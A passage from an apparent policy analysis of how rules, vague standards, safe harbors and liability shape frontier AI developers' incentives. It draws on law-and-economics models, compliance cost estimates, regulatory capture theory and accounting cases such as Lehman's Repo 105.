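A court could restore the ideal choice of 5 by setting damages at about 57% of the harm under the narrow range and 123% under the wide one. But it would need to know how uncertain the firm had been, which seems hard for a jury to determine.

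Vague legal standards may be more likely to make frontier AI developers too careless than too cautious. Calfee and Craswell found that too little caution is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the expected harm at that level is small, which shrinks the second term. Society presumably wants the risk of an AI catastrophe to be very low. If developers' guesses about the legal limit range widely compared with that low level, vagueness would make them less careful. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, since a risk-averse firm will give up more profit to avoid a large judgment.

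The firm prefers a known limit to the narrow standard only if the limit is above about 4.1, and to the wide standard only if it is above about 3.9. If the limit were below about 2.9, the firm would break it, choose a risk of 5 and pay the damages. Moving a known limit from 5 to 8 is worth 21 to the firm, about twice as much as replacing the narrow standard with a known limit of 5. A developer that asks for clarity may therefore care more about where the limit is set than about how clear it is.

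### Compliance and caution

Calfee and Craswell judge a firm's choice by comparing it with x*. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that for many laws nobody knows where x* is. This is true of frontier AI. He instead measures compliance as the probability that the authorities will judge the firm's choice lawful. In the worked example, this probability is 1 − F(x), which is 100% under the known limit of 5, 81% under the narrow standard and 46% under the wide one.

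Raskolnikov reran Calfee and Craswell's simulations to measure the probability of compliance. In one of them, the possible limits center on a social optimum of 500. As the law becomes vaguer, the risk the firm chooses falls from 497 to 407, then rises to 500 and 626. The probability that the firm complies falls at every step, from 100% to 82%, 50% and then 45%. Nine of the forty symmetrical scenarios broke this pattern, but only when uncertainty was so extreme that even a blatant violation had a real chance of being legal.

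Greater certainty also raised the firm's profit in 38 of the 40 scenarios, at least where the uncertainty was plausible. Raskolnikov thinks this explains why sophisticated firms constantly lobby regulators to clarify and narrow the law. In a survey that supports his view, an accounting firm asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would pay more tax in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning, and three-quarters said yes. But the businesses were only stating a preference, and they did not have to say how much more they would pay.

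Compliance in this sense is a poor measure of safety. The narrow standard in the example produces less compliance than the known limit but also less harm, because the firm acts more cautiously when it doesn't know exactly where the limit is. A regulator who cares about accidents should look at what the firm did, regardless of its chances in court.

Raskolnikov argues that clients press their lawyers to approve slightly less effort each time, and that without new government guidance, lawyers gradually read a vague standard more leniently. Frontier developers are few and well advised, so a standard like "appropriate safeguards" could weaken this way long before a court interpreted it.

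### When vagueness helps

Firms don't always lose from uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, found that the effect depends on how officials enforce the law:

- Firms lose when officials concentrate on the worst violations, as the authors explain in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A vaguer law makes it more likely that a given choice will look like an egregious violation, while a choice that turns out to be very safe earns no reward.
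- Firms that don't mind risk are indifferent to uncertainty unrelated to their own conduct, such as changes in the number of inspectors.
- Firms gain when they need approval in advance from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator approves only what appears to be clearly within the law, and with a vaguer law there is more chance that a firm's plan will appear to clear the bar by a wide margin.

The third result matters for frontier AI because several proposals would have officials evaluate models before release. If those officials could refuse approval and tended to do so in close cases, a developer might do better under a loose test than a precise one, contrary to the usual prediction that firms prefer precise rules.

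Uncertainty can also benefit the public when firms differ. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) starts from the fact that courts hold everyone to a common standard because they can't measure each person's costs of taking care. If everyone knows the standard, people with very different costs all do exactly what it requires.

In the earlier example, suppose one firm gains 16x − x² from risk and another gains 24x − x², so the ideal risk levels are 4 and 6. If the firms know the limit is 5, both choose 5, and the total net gain is 100. If the limit could instead be anywhere from 1 to 9, the first firm chooses about 4.6 and the second chooses 6, which raises the total to about 103 out of a possible 104. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this smoothing, because uncertainty removes the sudden drop in liability at the limit.

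Their other mechanism is projection, in which people who don't know what a court will consider reasonable use their own situation as evidence. A developer that finds safeguards cheap will tend to assume they are cheap for others too, and that courts will therefore expect them. Projection is probably weak among frontier developers, because they can learn a fair amount about each other's practices. Smoothing doesn't depend on ignorance about rivals, so it seems more relevant, provided that developers differ in what safety costs them.

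### A firm that cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the firm can always pay for the harm it causes. Suppose instead that it has only 10 available for damages. If it obeys a known limit of 5, it earns 75. If it ignores the law and takes a risk of 10, the level it would choose with no law, it gains 100, pays 10 in damages and keeps 90. That choice also earns 90 under either uncertain standard, and no other choice earns more. The firm therefore takes a risk of 10 whether the law is clear or uncertain, and victims recover only 10 of the 100 in expected harm.

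Clarity does help if the firm has more to lose. The known limit of 5 deters the firm once it has at least 25 at stake, because 25 is the extra profit from breaking the limit. The narrow standard deters it only at about 35. A clear rule can therefore deter some firms that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, but not a firm whose assets are worth less than the profit from breaking the rule.

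Rare catastrophes make the problem much worse. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $20 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $1 billion on a safeguard that would remove the danger entirely, even if it knew a court would hold it liable.

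Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI and cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem from studies of environmental liability. Governments can require such firms to buy insurance. The requirement is necessary because no firm wants to insure against damages it would never have to pay. But insurers usually cap their coverage, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and may be unable to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

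Enforcing rules before harm occurs avoids part of this problem. A regulator that catches a developer skipping a required test can fine it whether or not a disaster follows. In the example above, a guaranteed fine of $2 billion would outweigh the $1 billion in expected damages, and the developer could afford it. Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is far too small to have this effect. An order to halt the release would work even against a developer with no money.

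Van der Merwe and colleagues add another argument for rules that bind everyone in advance. How much liability deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. The developers most willing to release a powerful model may be those that most underestimate its risks, and the threat of a lawsuit won't restrain a company that expects no accident.

Regulating before harm occurs has its own weakness, because regulators have to know which precautions to demand. Liability leaves that choice to the developer, and if a feared risk never materializes, nobody pays for it. For these reasons, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare liability to a carbon price. They think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure that risk in advance, and they consider liability the best accountability tool available. Van der Merwe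 and colleagues would rather have both regulation and liability, but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

### What obeying a statute is worth in court

Breaking a safety statute usually hurts a defendant in a later lawsuit more than obeying it helps.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, treats an unexcused violation of a statute as negligence in itself, or "negligence per se", if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. Excuses include having taken reasonable care to comply and being confused by the way the statute presents its requirements. Some states instead presume negligence but let the defendant rebut it, or treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, according to Justia's *Negligence Per Se in Personal Injury Lawsuits*.

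In some courts, only fairly specific requirements have this effect. In *Heath v. La Mariana Apartments*, a three-year-old fractured his skull after falling through a gap of eight and three-quarter inches beside an apartment balcony's guardrail. The building code allowed nine inches when the apartments were built in 1982, but the city had since cut the maximum to four inches for new construction. The family argued that the code's general ban on conditions "dangerous to life" required the owner to narrow the gap. Bosson (2008) wrote for the New Mexico Supreme Court that this phrase was too broad and added little to the ordinary duty of care. It was therefore up to the jury to decide whether the owner had acted reasonably, and the jury had found that the owner was not negligent.

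If the code had plainly required old buildings to have four-inch gaps, the family would not have needed to persuade a jury that the owner was careless. A bright-line rule can therefore make a developer easier to sue. If the law required a named test before each release, an injured person could easily prove carelessness by showing that the developer had skipped it, but would still have to connect the skipped test to the injury. If the law required only "appropriate testing", the person would also have to prove that the developer's testing was inadequate.

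Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, so a developer can cite its compliance as evidence and still lose. How much that evidence counts may depend on what lawmakers decided. Geistfeld (2023) argues that courts ask whether a statute or regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the injured person's claim. On that view, a regulator's considered judgment that a safeguard is enough should help a developer more than proof that it filed a form on time.

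A developer's own promises can also count against it. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, the court asked what precautions were reasonable, even though few tugs then carried radios. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) infers that by publicly acknowledging catastrophic risks and committing to safety measures, frontier companies strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those measures.

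The worked example shows that a rule might do little for the firm under these doctrines. Suppose a statute sets a clear limit of 5, but a court can still find a firm negligent at a lower level, with the same odds as under the 1-to-9 standard. Above 5, the firm is certain to be liable. It chooses 5 and earns 62.5, slightly less than the 62.8 it earned with no statute. It would earn 75 under a truly known limit, but that requires a guarantee that it won't be held liable if it complies.

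### What a safe harbor changes

A safe harbor provides that guarantee. It differs from an ordinary rule because a firm outside it has not necessarily broken the law, as Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) explains. For example, an American employer can use the E-Verify system to show that a new worker is eligible for employment, but the worker may also be able to prove it in other ways.

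A safe harbor cannot hurt the firm in the example, because the firm can decline it. Under the 1-to-9 standard, if the state offers protection at a risk of 3, the firm ignores the offer and still earns 62.8. If the state offers protection at 4.5, the firm accepts and earns about 69.8. A mandatory limit of 3 would have cut its profit to 51. Developers therefore have a good reason to ask for safe harbors instead of rules.

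The effect on the public is more mixed. Protection at 4.5 lowers expected harm from 28.4 to about 20.3. But victims, who would have recovered 15.4 on average under the standard, now recover nothing, so their uncompensated loss rises from 13 to about 20.3. Protection at 7 would increase both expected harm and uncompensated loss to 49, because the firm would take more risk.

The example also assumes that the state can tie its protection to the actual level of risk. If the developer only has to publish documents to qualify, which was roughly the condition in Illinois's SB 3444, it can do so at any level of risk. It would then choose 10, just as it would with no liability.

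Lawmakers can make the protection weaker or narrower. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to shield certified developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, but not from claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws. It also suggests two milder versions. One would protect developers only for damage below some amount, such as $500 million. The other would presume that a certified developer was not liable unless the injured person proved otherwise, so the developer would still face some risk of liability.

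The $500 million version is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, which shielded developers only from claims over the largest disasters. It removes liability for smaller harms, where developers can afford to pay and the threat of being sued deters them most. A shield for catastrophes, like SB 3444's, removes a threat that was already too weak.

Weil and Arnold oppose broad safe harbors in comments that LawAI published as the authors' own views. They argue that nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work, so a legislature can't tell whether a safe harbor's conditions are worth the protection it gives up. Once protected, a developer has much less reason to take any precaution that the conditions don't mention. They add that granting immunity in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification would be historically unusual. Since a developer can already present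 its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, they see no need to make that evidence conclusive.

The main counterargument is that developers facing both regulation and unlimited lawsuits might abandon useful products. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this seriously and think a conditional liability shield might help balance innovation against safety. But they warn that it could keep safety practices from advancing beyond what the conditions require, and they reject a broad, unconditional shield for frontier developers. Their caution seems right while the proposed conditions are mostly disclosures, though a test that reliably tracked danger would make a much stronger case for protection.

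Safe harbors can also harm third parties. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that this harm is especially likely when intermediaries carry out the safe harbor, partly because intermediaries are risk-averse and hard to monitor. The people harmed can often sue the intermediary, so an independent evaluator whose certificate protected an AI developer might take on some of the legal risk that the developer avoided.

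## Who bears the cost of each form, and who shapes it?

Complying with a safety law costs money even if nobody sues. A developer has to hire people who know the law, set up a way to report incidents, maintain its safety documents and prepare for audits. These costs stay roughly the same whether it releases one model a year or ten. Others, such as testing, recur with each model. If the fixed costs are A per year and each model adds b, a developer that releases m models a year pays A + bm.

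In the invented example below, A is $5 million and b is $1 million.

| | Small developer | Medium developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Models released per year | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Compliance cost | $6 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| Cost per model | $6 million | $2.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Share of revenue | 30% | 1.6% | 0.075% |

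The fixed cost alone takes a quarter of the small developer's revenue and 0.025% of the large one's, so the law could put the small developer out of business while barely affecting the large one.

### Which form is heavier for a small developer?

To comply with a rule, a firm needs procedures. To comply with a standard, it needs lawyers and experts who can guess what a court or regulator will think adequate. Both are largely fixed costs. Kaplow's example of dry cleaners, who could not work out the environmental effects of their cleaning fluids on their own, suggests that small firms suffer more from standards than from rules. But under a standard, a court or regulator can also expect less of a firm with fewer users and less dangerous products, whereas a rule applies equally to everyone it covers unless its drafters write in exceptions.

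Suppose a rule makes every developer run a testing program that costs $3 million a year. Under a standard, $500,000 of testing might be enough for a small developer, while a large one would need $6 million. If legal advice about the standard costs each of them $1 million, the small developer pays $1.5 million and prefers the standard. If the advice costs $4 million, the small developer pays $4.5 million and prefers the rule. Advice is probably most expensive in a law's first years. The large developer prefers the rule in both cases, because the rule doesn't require more testing from developers with more resources.

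Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms. California's SB 53 defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). New York's lawmakers agreed to replace a test based on computing costs with the same revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In the example, a developer just above that threshold would spend 1.6% of its revenue on compliance. The drafters of the EU's code expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time, according to interface, a European think tank.

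Compute thresholds protect small firms less reliably. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found that fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained models with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball warns that the amount of compute used at the frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold eventually covers firms that may be unable to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, concluded that compute thresholds might need very frequent updates and should not be used alone. A revenue threshold avoids this problem but can miss a small company with a dangerous model.

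### Published estimates of the cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The analysis covers a demanding draft of the Act and assumes that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

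These items add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The investment needed to build the model rises much faster, from €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance costs fall as a share of it, from 1.34% to 0.07%. The invented table shows the same pattern, although even the higher share here is small.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips and a year of salaries. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million. The same compliance work would cost roughly 1.5% of that amount.

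Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who opposed New York's RAISE Act, asked several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the bill as it stood in June 2025. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Rinehart called the requirements heavy, but judging by these estimates, the companies the law now covers could easily afford the paperwork.

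The federal Bureau of Industry and Security also estimated how much time companies would spend complying with a proposed rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the government every quarter. It expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups objected that this was far too low, according to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* He adds that official paperwork estimates are often unreliable in both directions. A 2018 government review found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

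Other published figures mostly concern different kinds of AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost some systems as much as €400,000, or add 17% to development costs. Germany's statistical office put the cost of a "high-risk" system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. That category covers uses such as hiring, and a company that sells one modest hiring tool has much less revenue than a frontier developer to cover the cost.

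These are all forecasts, and they leave out delay, which may be a large developer's biggest cost. If a model will earn $5 billion a year, holding it back for 30 days postpones about $400 million in sales. Unlike paperwork, this cost grows with the developer's revenue. Large developers therefore have reason to care more about the state's power over releases than about reporting duties, which matches what they have asked for.

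### Why an industry might want regulation

Economists have long suspected that firms seek out regulation that appears to burden them. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. The state can keep out new competitors or hold back substitute products. An industry with a lot at stake will organize to get this help, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it.

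One of Stigler's examples was a bright-line rule, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Stigler's theory predicts that AI developers will support laws that keep out rivals, whatever form those laws take. A rule might be safer for them than a standard, because later officials would find a rule harder to reinterpret. It would count against the theory if strict laws passed despite developers' objections, or if developers supported laws that favored newcomers.

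James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a more specific prediction in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975). They asked why polluters preferred direct limits to taxes, even when both would cut pollution equally. In an invented example, ten identical firms each make 10 units of a polluting product and sell them for $10 each, which just covers their costs. The government wants to cut each firm's output to 8 units. With less for sale, the price rises to $12.

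Suppose it costs a firm 50 + q²/2 dollars to make q units. Under a direct limit of 8 units, its costs are $82 and its revenue is $96, so it makes a profit of $14. To reduce output to the same level with a tax, the government has to charge $4 per unit. The firm then pays $32 in tax and loses $18. The limit works like a cartel agreement that the government enforces, as long as new firms can't enter and share the profits.

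Buchanan and Tullock's argument doesn't predict a preference for rules over standards, because the tax is as much a bright-line rule as the limit. The closest thing to the tax in AI law is liability for all the harm a model causes, so their argument suggests that developers should prefer requirements about their conduct to such liability. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield fits this. Anthropic's 2024 request for liability instead of enforcement before harm doesn't fit very well, though Anthropic wanted the quality of a developer's precautions to affect the outcome. The cartel effect also requires a law that restricts output, which a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't do.

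Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) showed that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. In the table at the start of this section, the large developer pays $15 million a year to comply. It gains overall if the law drives small developers out and their customers bring it more than that in profit.

A developer following this strategy would want high fixed costs and few exemptions. It would have no general preference between rules and standards, since either can be the heavier burden for a small firm. The companies' requests offer only weak support for this explanation. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, with its thresholds for revenue and research spending, would exempt the smallest rivals but could still burden a medium-sized one.

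### When one firm can influence the requirement

The models of legal uncertainty in the previous section assume that a firm can only guess at the law, but a large firm may be able to change it. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model a regulator that watches what firms do before deciding what a standard requires.

A regulator is considering a precaution that would benefit other people by s. It would cost the firm either a low amount, c_L, or a high amount, c_H, and s lies between the two. The precaution is therefore worth taking only if its cost is low. The firm knows its own cost, but the regulator knows only the probability, p, that it is low.

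Under a rule, the regulator has to decide first. It wants the greatest total benefit after costs, so it requires the precaution if s is at least as large as the expected cost, pc_L + (1 − p)c_H. Under a standard, the firm first chooses whether to take the precaution. The regulator sees the choice and sets the requirement, and the firm pays an adjustment cost, k, if it then changes its choice.

Suppose s is $75 million, c_L is $10 million and c_H is $100 million. These values are proportional to ones that Kotowski and colleagues use, but the values of p and k are invented. If p is 50%, the precaution has an expected cost of $55 million and an expected net benefit of $20 million, so a rule would require it.

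Now suppose the regulator uses a standard and k is 70. If the firm skips the precaution, ordering it later would cost at least 80, even if the firm's own cost is low. That is more than the benefit of 75, so the regulator won't order it. The firm knows this and skips the precaution.

If k is only 15, skipping the precaution no longer prevents a late order, because the regulator would expect the order to cost 55 + 15, or 70, and would issue it. The firm therefore takes the precaution from the start. The regulator can then set a lax requirement and let the firm decide whether to keep the precaution. A high-cost firm pays 15 to drop it, and a low-cost firm keeps it because keeping it costs only 10. The regulator gets the right final outcome without having to ask the firm about its costs.

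| | Firm's expected cost | Expected net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 55 | 20 |
| Standard, adjustment costs 15 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Standard, adjustment costs 70 | 0 | 0 |

The firm does better under the standard in both cases, but society does better only when adjustment is cheap. Kotowski and colleagues compare the forms by their benefit to society and don't ask which one the firm would lobby for, but the firm's preference follows from these costs. If p were below about 28%, however, the rule would require nothing, and the firm could do no better under a standard.

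The result changes when there are many small firms, because none of them can affect the requirement alone and so none has a reason to hide its costs. If adjustment is cheap and the regulator is uncertain enough, low-cost firms take the precaution and high-cost firms don't, which shows the regulator how common each type is. In one example from the paper, a standard produces a net benefit of 0.076 per firm (where the high cost is 1), while the best rule produces no net benefit. The standard still imposes costs, because low-cost firms turn out to have done too much 55% of the time and high-cost firms have to catch up the other 45%. If adjusting costs more than a low-cost firm would spend on the precaution, the regulator learns nothing from the firms' choices and the standard loses its advantage.

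Frontier AI is closer to the case of one large firm, and some of its precautions are very expensive to add late. If a developer could remove dangerous biological information from its training data, doing so before training might be fairly cheap, while doing it afterwards could mean training the model again. A regulator applying "reasonable care" to a finished model might hesitate to order that, and a developer who knew this would have a reason to wait. The developer would gain less by delaying a filter on the model's answers, because a filter is much easier to add later.

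The model therefore gives large developers a reason to prefer standards, contrary to the usual prediction that firms want certainty. The strength of that reason depends on who applies the standard, because a frontier developer probably has more influence over a specialist agency that deals with five companies than over a jury.

Several of the model's assumptions limit the conclusion. In the model, the regulator can order a firm to adjust but can't fine it for doing too little, and a large enough fine would remove much of the advantage of waiting. The regulator in the model also knows how much the precaution would benefit the public, which is rarely true of AI safeguards. And there are several frontier developers, so one that adopts a safeguard early may reveal that the others can afford it too.

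### Writing the rule or setting the custom

A developer that wants to influence a rule has to act before the text is final, by writing to legislators, testifying, or helping draft the numbers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This pattern is consistent with regulatory capture, but legislators may also have copied existing practices because they knew companies could carry them out.

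A developer can shape a standard through its own conduct. When a court or regulator decides what care was reasonable, the normal practice of leading companies is an obvious place to start. Courts can demand more than an industry's custom, as the tugboat case showed, but somebody has to persuade them that the whole industry was too careless. This influence leaves less of a public record than a letter to a legislator. It can also hurt small firms, since a court may compare a startup's precautions with those of a company a thousand times its size.

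SB 53 formally lets developers set the custom. They design their own risk management, and government bodies check their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had suggested that companies' own frameworks might lead the industry toward agreed risk thresholds. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). If regulators later adopt those practices as technical standards, a custom that developers created will have become a rule.

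Developers can also influence a rule after its number is fixed. A threshold of 10^26 operations depends on which operations count, such as those used to generate training data with another model or those spent on an abandoned training run. Whoever writes the counting method can therefore change which models exceed the threshold without amending the statute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two open sets of guidelines for such counts. The European Commission drafted one, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the other.

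President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave developers a role in the federal process but not the power to set its threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model", and the tests are classified. But the order directs agencies to design the voluntary review framework "with AI developers", who can also help select the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. Being selected could be commercially valuable to those partners.

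The order became milder before Trump signed it. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government access to models for 90 days, according to TechTarget, while the final version allows up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, the lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That account doesn't show that developers caused the change.

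Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). However, Semafor reported on August 4, the day of a White House meeting about the framework, that the three companies and Meta had not yet seen its details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

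The federal threshold is secret, so it works like a rule only for companies that have been told what it is. They can check a model against it before release, while everyone else has to guess, as they would under an open standard. Even some companies involved in the discussions may have had to guess, since one of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

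The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which developers let others download. This could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders by putting fewer obstacles in their way. But some smaller labs told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A voluntary review could then raise rivals' costs without requiring anything of them.

### How strong is the case for capture?

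Regulators need to talk to developers, because developers have most of the relevant knowledge. Ball points out that this also makes capture likely. When a field is highly technical, officials find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate, even if nobody behaves corruptly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests limiting the problem by having laboratory staff take turns serving on government-led working groups and step aside under conflict-of-interest rules. The group that handles loss of control over AI would be independent of whichever laboratory had filed a report.

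Ball also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulation to keep out competitors. He worries as much about other industries capturing the regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers might press a powerful AI regulator for rules that protect their own work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's answers. That kind of capture would hurt frontier developers.

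Not all small firms see safety laws as a threat. Some startups and investors supported New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. They may have expected the coverage threshold to exempt them, or wanted the large developers they depend on to be safer.

A large developer's support for a law is poor evidence of regulatory capture. The developer may gain from the law at its rivals' expense, but it may also believe the law will prevent accidents, or want to stop competitors from cutting corners on safety. Developers with different motives would react differently to an amendment. One that wanted to burden its small rivals would oppose exempting them, while one that wanted to stop a race to release unsafe models would care much more about whether the law covered its strongest competitors.

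## What happened in banking and accounting?

Accountants and bankers have worked under both bright-line rules and open standards for decades, so there is a record of how firms responded to each. The comparisons are clearer in accounting, because countries have written different kinds of requirements for the same transactions. American accounting standards contain many numerical tests, while the international standards that most other countries follow rely more on general principles. In 2017, Raskolnikov noted, the United States was the only developed nation still resisting the international standards, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) preferred the greater certainty of the American ones.

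### Aiming just below the number

An airline that borrows money to buy a jet has to show the debt on its balance sheet. For decades, an American airline could lease the jet instead, make similar payments and show no debt. Under a 1976 accounting standard, it had to record the lease as a purchase if the lease ran for at least 75% of the jet's useful life, or if the payments had a present value of at least 90% of the jet's price. (Two other tests caught leases that transferred ownership or let the airline buy the jet cheaply at the end.)

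Under the old test, an airline that leased a $100 million jet with a 25-year life for 18 years recorded $90 million of debt if the lease payments were worth $90 million, but none if they were worth $89 million. SEC staff estimated in 2005 that American companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases that did not appear as debt. Nobody knows how much of this came from deals designed around the test, since many ordinary office rentals would have stayed off the balance sheet anyway. Standard-setters later replaced this easily avoided rule with one that was broader but no vaguer. Since 2019, companies have had to put almost all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet.

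The investment bank Lehman Brothers exploited a different threshold before it collapsed in September 2008. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. This is effectively a loan, and accountants normally record it as one. But a firm could record a sale if it had given up control of the securities. Keeping control depended partly on having enough cash from the deal to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing the securities, and the official guidance treated 98% of their value as enough.

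Lehman gave its lenders $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, in deals it called "Repo 105". Because the cash was worth only about 95% of the securities, Lehman could record the loan as a sale. It accepted the worse terms for that reason. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it used the cash to pay other debts. After the quarter ended, it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that these deals removed about $39 billion from the balance sheet at the end of 2007, $49 billion in the first quarter of 2008 and $50 billion in the second. In the second quarter of 2008, they cut Lehman's reported net leverage, roughly its assets per dollar of equity, from 13.9 to 12.1. No American law firm would give Lehman an opinion that the deals were true sales, so it relied on an opinion from a London firm under English law.

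Valukas found plausible claims against Lehman's senior executives and its auditor, Ernst & Young, because the published accounts gave a misleading picture of the firm. The claims were plausible even if Lehman had complied with the accounting standard, a question he left open. The open-ended duty not to mislead investors therefore covered conduct that the specific test may have allowed, but it did not stop Lehman at the time.

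### Would vaguer standards have worked better?

Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manage earnings, or make profits look better or steadier than they were. The auditors recalled 515 attempts, which the researchers analyzed in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002). Managers tended to structure transactions around precise standards, as the airline did with its lease. When a standard was imprecise, they tended instead to make a convenient judgment, for example about how many customers would fail to pay.

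Auditors were also less likely to demand a correction in these two situations. An auditor can hardly object to a lease at 89% when the limit is 90%, and has trouble proving that a client's estimate is wrong when the standard requires only a reasonable one. Making the standard vaguer may therefore change how companies manipulate their accounts without reducing manipulation. The study can't show whether precise or vague standards lead to more manipulation overall, because it includes only the attempts that auditors noticed and remembered.

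In an experiment reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced financial officers to classify the same lease. Some applied a standard with numerical thresholds and others applied one without them. Those without thresholds were less likely to report aggressively by keeping the lease off the balance sheet.

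The researchers concluded that officers with the vaguer standard were keener to report the deal's economic substance because they worried more that regulators would challenge their decision. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this caution when a standard is only slightly uncertain. But the officers had no bonus or share price at stake, and they did not have months to find a lawyer who would approve the answer they wanted.

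In *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* (2012), Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler tested whether rules protect companies from lawsuits. A detailed rule might give a company a defense, or it might make a violation easier to prove, as it can in negligence cases. The researchers scored American standards by how many rule-like features they had, such as numerical thresholds and exceptions, and compared the scores with securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misleading accounts. Violations of more rule-like standards were less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Once shareholders had sued, the type of standard made no detectable difference to the outcome.

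This supports the idea that firms want rules because rules reduce their legal risk, but it may not carry over fully to AI. Shareholders in these cases usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and breaking one of hundreds of technical rules can look like an honest mistake. Someone suing an AI developer for negligence would not have to prove knowledge or recklessness. The study is also observational. Standards with many rules cover different subjects from those with few, and shareholders may care more about some subjects.

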